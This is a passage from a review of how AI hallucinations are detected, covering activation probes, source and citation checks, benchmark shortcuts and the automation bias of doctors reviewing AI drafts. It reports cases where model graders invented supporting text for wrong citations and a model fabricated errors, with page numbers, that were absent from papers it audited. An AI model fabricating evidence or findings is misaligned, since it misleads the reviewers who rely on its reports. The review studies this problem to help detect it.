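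A bigger worry is that a probe may learn something other than truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a popular test set that mixes three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when the task was to turn structured data into prose, compared with roughly half on the other two tasks. A rule that simply flagged every response to the data task did about as well as published detectors. A linear probe could also perfectly recognise the data prompts' distinctive format from the activations, so a probe trained on this set may be detecting the format of the prompt.

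Even a good probe is limited by its training data and by the information in the model's activations. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on made-up names, dates and citations, but they note that many factual errors assert a false relationship between real things. A probe can also miss claims that have become outdated. If a model learned a legal rule before a court overturned it, its activations contain no record of the later decision unless that decision is in the prompt.

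### Checking each claim against a supplied source

Detectors in this family take a document and a claim, and output whether the document supports the claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to the given document". A claim fails if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or cannot be verified from it. Such a claim closely matches what earlier sections called an unsupported statement.

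The checker can be a small model built for the job, like MiniCheck or the later FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters. FaithLens returns a verdict with a short explanation, so a doctor can see which part of the transcript conflicts with the note. Si and colleagues trained it partly by rewarding explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict. That should make the explanations useful, but it doesn't guarantee that they describe how FaithLens reached its own verdict.

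A general-purpose model can do the same job when used as a grader. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave graders a paragraph from a court opinion or legal brief with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation named no page. The grader had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Verma created errors by replacing the cited case with another or by changing only the page number.

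Graders nearly always caught citations to an unrelated case but often accepted the wrong page of the right case. In one example, the paragraph quoted a rule that courts must read statements in context, but the page supplied was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly contained the supporting language. In about two-thirds of the missed page errors that Verma analysed, the grader invented support in this way. A reviewer who reads only the grader's explanation could therefore end up more confident in a bad citation. When Verma told the graders to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic, they caught more wrong pages but also rejected more good citations.

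Checking text against a source cannot detect errors in the source itself. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which splits text into claims before testing them, warns that a high score shows consistency with the document, not truth. In the invented example of the scribe's note, the false line about lisinopril would pass, and the verdict on metformin would depend on which document the checker received.

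To detect omissions, the checker works in reverse, taking relevant facts from the recording and testing whether the note contains them. Either check takes more computation when there are more claims or the source is longer, because the checker usually has to process both. Using a small checker reduces the computation needed for each pass.

### Splitting an answer into claims and searching for evidence

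A detector that isn't given a source can search for one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual design. One model splits each sentence into claims, a search tool fetches evidence for each claim, and another model labels the claim as supported or not supported. The system then combines the labels into a judgement of the whole answer. FActScore introduced this approach for long texts in 2023, and SAFE and VeriScore developed it in 2024. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 has a similar design.

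A detector that labels claims only as supported or unsupported gives the same label to a claim that the evidence contradicts and a claim for which the search found nothing. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: support, refute and not enough information. The third label accurately shows that the evidence is insufficient, but a person still has to decide what to do with the claim.

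Splitting can also change what a sentence means. For example, "The trial found no benefit in patients over 75" might become "The trial found no benefit". Wang and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting only when necessary. Their system maps the links between the people, things and dates in a sentence. If the links form a single network and no two items are more than three links apart, a model judges the whole sentence against ten search snippets. Otherwise, the model judges each link separately, using the full sentence as context, and searches again for any that remain uncertain. If any link is refuted, the system treats the whole sentence as refuted.

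Search can catch outdated statements that signals inside a model would miss, because the web may report that a court has overturned a rule. But it cannot verify private facts, such as whether a particular patient has ever smoked, and it will miss a mistake that web pages repeat. It is also slow and expensive because, as Obeso and colleagues point out, a single sentence may produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

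### Fixed checks

Some checks, such as looking up a citation in a database, need no judgement about meaning. The best-known example in law came after lawyers filed briefs citing invented cases. In *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, Lissner (2024) announced a lookup service based on CourtListener, the nonprofit Free Law Project's database of US court decisions. The service covered nearly ten million citations at the time and now covers about 18 million, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

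A user submits up to about 50 pages of text. The program picks out the citations, standardizes their abbreviations and looks up each one by volume, law report and page. It returns a matching case, several possible matches, or a message that it found none. It does not look up statutes or law journals. *CheckIfExist* (2026) checks academic references in a similar way, by querying CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three databases of scholarly publications.

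A missing record does not prove that a citation is fake. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) tested a commercial tool that uses CourtListener. The tool correctly rejected made-up citations, but it gave the same "not found" message for real cases cited only to Westlaw, a subscription service, and rejected others because the brief had abbreviated their names. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools for academic references and found comparable problems, including incomplete databases and errors in extracting references from the text.

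Another fixed check is to search a quotation's source for the quoted words. Verma reproduces a court filing that cites a real case, Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, but attributes to it a quotation that is not in the opinion. Checking only that the case exists would miss this error, but searching the opinion for the quotation would catch it. Text search would also have helped the graders in Verma's experiment. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page that was supposed to contain a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page.

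The search has to allow for harmless differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether models can back up clinical claims with exact quotations, accepts a quotation on any of three grounds:

- The quotation matches the source character for character.
- It matches once the program ignores capitals, spacing, reference markers and styles of dash or quotation mark.
- It contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two must remain.

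The last rule can pass a quotation that reverses its source's meaning. If a guideline reads "This medicine is not recommended in pregnancy", the quotation "This medicine is … recommended in pregnancy" passes. Even an exact quotation may be unrelated to the claim beside it. The study also uses model graders to judge whether the claim has support. Fixed checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can only establish that a case or a string of words exists.

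### One misused case, five detectors

In 2025 a lawyer in a federal case in Pennsylvania cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a state appeal decision from 2007. According to the lawyer, it emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, report that the case is real but contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. Suppose a legal research tool had produced the same sentence:

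| Detector | What it has to work with | Could it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | Ten answers about what Blackwell decided | Only if the answers differ |
| Signals inside the model | A real case name, court and page | Probably not, if the probe looks for invented names |
| Check against a source | The sentence and pages 1128–29 of the decision | Yes, if it reads the pages closely |
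| Claim splitting and search | Separate claims and whatever the search finds | Only if it tests what Blackwell itself decided |
| Fixed check | A valid citation and no quotation | No |

Agreement checks could fail because the rule sounds like something a defamation case would contain, so a model might attribute it to Blackwell every time. Claim splitting could fail if the splitter produces two separate claims, that Blackwell v. Eskin is a 2007 Pennsylvania decision and that defamation plaintiffs must identify the statements they object to. The first is true, and a search may well find legal websites that support the second. The error is in attributing the rule to Blackwell, which neither claim does.

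The source check suits this error best because it compares the rule with the decision itself. Verma's results suggest it could still give the wrong result if the cited pages discuss a different aspect of defamation. Someone also has to obtain those pages before the check can be run.

Liu and colleagues tested an agent (a model that chooses its own next steps) that combines several of these checks. It lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then has up to 30 steps to look up cases, search legal databases and the web, and read the decisions it finds, and it updates the list after each step. An agent like this could find Blackwell, read it and detect that the rule is missing. But about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The agent also sometimes ran out of steps, in some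 cases after repeating failed searches.

Requiring a tool to quote the passage behind each legal claim could make this error easier to catch. A text search could detect an invented quotation, and a lawyer could quickly see when a real passage was irrelevant.

### What a customer can run

Researchers sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors use only text, grey-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use activations. A customer who can reach a model only through an interface can run the black-box methods, which include semantic entropy estimated by counting, source checks, claim search and fixed checks. The customer can compute probability scores only if the provider releases token probabilities. GPT-4 did not provide these when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it later did.

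A customer who cannot probe the model that wrote an answer can instead pass the finished text through a second, openly available model and probe that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes transferred fairly well to text from other models. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses an observer model in a similar way to flag statements that a source document does not support. This method requires an extra pass through the second model, which may lack the knowledge needed to assess what a larger model wrote.

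Li and colleagues found that gathering evidence usually accounts for most of a detector's cost. Methods that need repeated answers consistently cost more than the cheap methods that reuse a single answer. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) describes a free connector that lets people ask for citation checks in an ordinary chat, so a law firm can run some fixed checks with little technical work.

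Buyers of a finished product may have less access than someone who uses the underlying model directly. A clinic with an AI scribe may be unable to submit the same recording ten times, which rules out semantic entropy. It can still check a note against the recording or transcript, but only if the vendor lets it keep one of them.

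## How well automatic detectors find hallucinations

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen sound output. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to score sound outputs higher than hallucinations. A yes-or-no detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an AUROC of 0.85.

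AUROC doesn't depend on a detector's threshold or on how common hallucinations are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. But the number of false alarms depends on both, so a clinic can't use AUROC alone to predict how many its doctors will see.

### Scores that came from the test sets

Some of the best published scores reflect how researchers built the test sets. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six question-and-answer test sets. They ran all 22 on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a handful on 11 others. In four of the six test sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in wording.

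To measure this shortcut, they built a control that compares only the words of the two answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of general questions, and 0.89 on a set about legal cases. Their own detector, DRIFT, compares a model's activations at several layers and scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When the model wrote its answers freely instead, DRIFT's score dropped to 0.62. Several other published methods scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on HaluEval even with the shortcut available.

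Incorrect labels can also inflate detectors' scores. Many studies count an answer as hallucinated if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine". Only one word in eleven matches, which gives a ROUGE score of 0.17. The usual cut-off is 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Long answers often fall below the cut-off for this reason, so a detector that merely responds to length will score well.

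*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) relabelled the answers with GPT-4o-mini and scored six detectors again. The largest drop was in perplexity's AUROC, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions answered by Mistral 7B. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71 on average for Mistral, and barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B. Simple measures of answer length often did as well as the more elaborate detectors.

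GPT-4o-mini's labels were also imperfect. On 200 answers, each judged by three people, its agreement score with the human judgments was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

### One detector, several scores

RAGTruth is the collection in PARALLAX that most resembles a professional tool, because its answers draw on supplied documents and experts labelled them. Most methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which is close to guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method fell in this range, but their results table lists two exceptions, 0.78 for a method that compares activations across repeated answers and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM.

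In OpenHalDet, their benchmark of 16 detectors, Li and colleagues obtained much higher scores on RAGTruth, up to 0.84. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, appears in both studies and in the work of Dubanowska and colleagues, so it shows how far a score can move:

| Test of SAPLMA | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, in PARALLAX | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth, in PARALLAX | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 |
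| RAGTruth, in OpenHalDet | Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD (Dubanowska and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 0.55 |

The gap on RAGTruth may be due to who wrote the answers. Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers, which GPT-4o-mini then labelled. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's expert labels, so Llama 3.3 was probably reading answers from other models. If so, its activations may contain less information about whether the writer was guessing. But Obeso and colleagues found that their probes transferred fairly well to other models' text, so this may not fully explain the gap.

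The mix of tasks in RAGTruth is another possible explanation. Dubanowska and colleagues scored 0.71 on it for Llama 2 7B simply by flagging every response to one task. The published detector ReDeEP scored 0.73 on the whole set, but 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 on the three tasks separately. Li and colleagues don't break down their RAGTruth scores by task, so some of their 0.70 to 0.84 could come from recognising the task.

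SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored a more encouraging 0.91 on HaluBench. Across 12 models, both averaged 0.88. But an automatic grader supplied the labels, and the word-only control scored 0.77 on the same collection. The probes evidently detect something beyond wording, but less than one would infer from 0.91 alone.

The larger problem for anyone who wants to use a probe is that it can fail on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, which consists of reading-comprehension questions. All five had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55. DRIFT did even worse when Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on medical questions and tested it on HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.33. A clinic that bought a probe trained on public data would have no good reason to expect it to work on the clinic's own notes without testing it on them first.

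Detectors' scores also depend on the type of output. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 at detecting wrong calls to software tools. On summaries of news articles, which are closer to what an AI scribe writes, no detector exceeded 0.70 on any of the four main models. Access to a model's internals raised the best scores but not the typical ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, detectors averaged 0.66 whether they used token probabilities, activations or text alone.

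These results cover detectors based on repeated answers, token probabilities, activations and a model's stated confidence, but not detectors that compare a claim with a source, search the web or look up a citation. The tested models were also fairly small and openly available, so the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

### Capable models with evidence to check against

Detectors that compare claims with evidence have improved as the underlying models have. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. The model's verdicts matched one person's on 90.2% of 102 claims and another's on 95.0% of 101. The two people agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both judged.

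Half of the claims in each sample were ones Gemini had flagged as unsupported, which allows a rough estimate of precision. The first person disagreed with Gemini on 10 claims. Even if all 10 were among the roughly 51 flagged claims, about 80% of the flags were right. The same reasoning gives about 90% for the second person. Both estimates assume that the claims were a fair sample of each kind of verdict. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on how many claims of each kind there were before sampling.

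Results on open-ended facts are weaker. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a GPT-5.6 model labelled claims from machine-written biographies, and two people with web access checked 109 of the English ones. The model agreed with people on 75.7% of claims, while the people agreed with each other on 88.1%. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found even lower agreement on scientific topics, where VeriScore, the claim-and-search system from 2024, matched annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field 69% of the time.

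Raw agreement can make a checker look better than it is when most claims are true, because two judges who nearly always say "true" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. VeriScore's kappa with the annotators was only 0.27, even though they worked mainly from search results that VeriScore had retrieved. In arts and humanities, the annotators agreed with each other on 73% of claims, but their kappa was only 0.06, so there was hardly any ground truth for a detector to match.

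Comparisons with experts also show that a right verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) gave models 84 false claims about science, each misrepresenting a study, and compared their reasoning with that of expert fact-checkers. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, reached the right verdict most often, but GPT-5's reasoning was closer to the experts'. Since every claim was false, a model that rejected everything would have got every verdict right, and the test could not measure how often models reject true claims.

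*GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that breaks each claim into parts and has more than one model check each part. The system matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against documents. Unlike most of the other results here, this one is protected against tuning to the test, because the developers froze the system before the first test claim and ran each claim once.

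### When hallucinations are rare

Many of these test sets contain far more errors than a good professional tool would make, which flatters a detector's precision:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

If 2% of 1,000 outputs contain a hallucination, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 16, misses 4 and raises 98 false alarms, so only 14% of its flags are correct (its precision). Specificity would have to be about 98.4% for half the flags to be correct at this prevalence.

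The same detector has much higher precision where errors are common. GauntletScore cites an October 2026 leaderboard from Vectara on which the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied text. The detector's precision would be about 36% at the lowest of those rates and 66% at the highest.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors at a realistic prevalence of errors. Two experts, who had not seen any detector's output, compared 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with the papers. They looked for statements that the paper contradicted or did not support, such as a reviewer giving a threshold of 0.5 when the paper used 0.2. They found 20, or 1.7%. People wrote these reviews, so the errors are human, but a detector faces the same task of comparing a text with a long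 source.

| Detector | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141 sound reviews) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without that training | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |

The trained version of Qwen3-32B had 87% precision and 85% sensitivity on artificial data in which about half the reviews contained a planted error. On the real reviews, its sensitivity was higher, but its precision fell to 7%, mostly because errors were much rarer. Lin and colleagues also inspected 200 of the flags a trained detector raised in a larger pool of 13,803 reviews, and only 11 were real errors. Some false alarms arose when a reviewer had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

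Claude Opus 4.7's result is the best evidence here that a detector can be precise even when errors are rare. Its specificity was 99.7%, and newer models may do better. But there were only 20 errors to find, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 64% to 95%. The experts may also have missed some errors, in which case a few of the false alarms in the table would be correct detections.

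A capable model may not be this precise. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the artificial reviews with planted errors, but its overall figures imply that it also flagged about 70% of the unaltered ones. Small verifiers built to check text against a source were only 51% or 52% accurate on whole reviews, hardly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining evidence from different parts of a long technical paper.

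### Tests with known errors

Another way to test a checker is to give it documents with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 serious errors that their authors had acknowledged. Each model read a full paper, including its figures, and listed every error it could find. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a sensitivity of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The models rarely found the same errors across eight runs.

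Newer systems do far better on at least part of this set. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested two approaches on SPOT's 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while the Paper Assistant Tool found 26 (89.7%). The tool splits a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and uses a search engine to check the combined report.

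Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress because o3's figure covers all kinds of error, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when allowed four attempts. The 2026 test also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. Even so, the tool found 26 of 29 errors in one run, which is a large improvement.

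The SPOT comparison doesn't report precision for the new tool. The closest substitute is a survey of authors who tried earlier versions before submitting papers to two conferences. Over 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other considered it mostly or entirely factual. Authors can evidently benefit from a checker that is often wrong because they know their papers well enough to dismiss bad comments quickly, which may be harder for a doctor checking a colleague's note.

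Precision measured against an answer key may be too low in these tests, because a flagged passage that isn't on the key may still be wrong. Son and colleagues counted every such flag in SPOT as a false alarm because they judged from case studies that real but unlisted errors were very unlikely. Lovering and colleagues (2025) reached a different view in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, for which experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in Lovering and colleagues' study found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies, and that most of the other problems that models flagged were genuine errors in the original papers.

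Parekh and colleagues ran a small test in September 2026. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase. They then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors. It found 3 of 6 errors in two papers given one at a time, and 18 of 30 in ten papers given in two small batches. When they gave it the other 48 papers, it found only 4 of 144 errors and made up others, such as a "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers.

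Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but they submitted the 48 papers in six batches of eight, and the model found 71% of the errors in a "small" batch of seven. One extra paper seems unlikely to account for such a drop. The model had to fetch every paper from a link, so the fetching may have failed without warning, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations. They also tested only one model, on its free tier, with a single scored run per condition.

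The invented phrases matter whatever caused them, because a reader could not have told the reports containing them from genuine ones by format or tone. A text search would have exposed them immediately, since none appeared in any of the papers. Any system that uses a model to find errors can likewise search the source text for the passages the model reports.

### Ranking, estimating and blocking

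The figures best support using detectors to rank outputs for human review. In HalluPeer, a person who read only the 272 reviews that the trained Qwen3-32B flagged would have seen all 20 errors, while a random 272 would have contained about 5. A precision of 7% is tolerable here because the alternative is to read everything. But the detector must do clearly better than chance on the organisation's own outputs, and many of the probes and uncertainty scores in PARALLAX would not. The reviewer must also stay attentive through a dozen false alarms for each real error.

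Estimating a hallucination rate is harder. The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 23% of the reviews, nearly 14 times the true rate of 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 reviews, the true number, but only because its three misses and three false alarms cancelled out. A detector's raw count can therefore serve as an estimate only alongside a sample that people have labelled. Even with labels, when two people disagree on 12% of claims, as in *Truth in Contrast*, they may struggle to tell whether the true rate is 2% or 4%.

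Blocking outputs automatically requires the most accuracy, because nobody sees the mistakes. The detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would reduce the hallucination rate among released outputs from 2% to about 0.45%, but it would also withhold one in ten sound outputs. For an AI scribe, that could mean deleting a correct allergy warning, which replaces a possible hallucination with an omission. At Claude Opus 4.7's level of accuracy, blocking would have removed 17 of the 20 faulty reviews, along with 3 sound ones. Many organisations would accept that result, but they would first need to reproduce it on their own material. Blocking is easier to justify for fixed checks, such as withholding a quotation that does not appear in the document it cites.

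## How well professionals catch errors when they review AI output

Vendors, ministers and professional bodies often respond to concerns about hallucination by saying that a qualified person checks every draft. The evidence for this safeguard is mixed. In experiments with planted errors, professionals caught between about a third and nearly nine-tenths of them. They seem to do best when looking for errors is their only task, and much worse when they are using AI to do other work.

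### Planted errors

In the most direct test, set in primary care, Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) asked 20 practising doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. *Medical Economics*' "Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages" lists them: a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug.

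In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. A vendor's figure for how often doctors edit drafts is therefore weak evidence that they are catching mistakes. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

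This was a small simulation with only four errors. In practice, doctors might catch more errors if they know the patient, or fewer if they have many messages left to answer. The errors in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were also closer to omissions than to hallucinations, since the main fault in each was a missing warning.

Training may not stop professionals from missing errors in AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for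 the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed advice, the drop on those was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without it.

Professionals do much better as proofreaders. In a 2024 experiment described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. These readers knew they were looking for errors, but the errors also differed in kind from those in Biro's study, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

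*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE, found that cardiologists identified most of the model's hallucinations, and that cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors in their assessments. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, though they often described them as mild. That figure includes only the hallucinations they noticed, so it could be too low.

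Evidence on lawyers and consultants is thinner. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a US public defender described reading real cases cited by legal research tools and finding that they didn't contain the principles they were cited for. Liu and colleagues counted over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, but could not count the bad citations that lawyers removed before filing. The number of such filings has grown each year despite court sanctions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review a field experiment that measured how much Boston Consulting Group consultants relied on AI, but not whether they checked its output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that there has been little research on how people check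 AI output in their ordinary work.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

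*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans and also found that experience helped. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when a false AI finding accompanied the same scans. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. Another small study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that more advanced radiology residents were much less susceptible to misleading estimates. The protection provided by a qualified person's review therefore varies widely, depending on the reviewer.

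A related problem is complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system that usually works. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. Biro and colleagues suspected that their doctors had become less attentive because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. If they are right, each remaining error becomes more likely to go unnoticed as AI improves. For example, if a scribe makes 60 errors per 1,000 notes and doctors catch half, 30 remain. If the scribe's errors fall to 30 but doctors now catch only a third, 20 remain. Errors in the final notes have then fallen by a third, while the vendor's figures would show a drop of half.

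Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to catch, since readers may take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it covers did not test it directly. Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from scans and ratings, which contain hardly any prose. The difficulty of checking is a better-supported explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. To verify "Never smoked" in an AI scribe's note, for example, a doctor would have to remember the whole conversation or replay it.

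In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. This share was about the same under time pressure, but the resulting mistakes were larger. The sample was too small for formal statistical tests.

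Careful review also uses up the time that AI is supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 41% said they correct nearly all of their AI-written notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

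Omissions can be very common, and they leave nothing in the draft for a reviewer to notice. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a program that looks for facts missing from machine-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of 25 summaries, the program found at least one omission that two clinicians independently confirmed.

### Source links, warnings and second readers

Source links make an answer quicker to check, but they can also make a wrong answer seem more credible. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. After answering alone, they saw an answer with cited sources from a retrieval system called CORA, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

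Doctors gave up correct answers more often when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors decided for themselves what counted as support, so some may have rated a source generously because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. The experiment also required them to assess every source, which a busy doctor might not do.

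Source links may help more with speed than with catching errors. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot study of heart-failure records, found that doctors who relied on source-linked summaries often reviewed the records faster without losing accuracy.

General warnings are easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. More specific information seems to work better. Telling people where a system tends to fail improved their checking in three domains.

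Warnings can also be specific to the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The traffic light is itself an automatic detector, and a wrong green light could presumably mislead doctors as CORA's citations did.

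Another option is to give the draft to a second reader before the responsible professional signs it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, a 2018 study of speech recognition, counted errors at each stage:

| Stage | Errors in 75 discharge summaries | Errors in 83 office notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 3,892 | 2,513 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 195 | 128 |
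| After the doctor signed | 163 | 53 |

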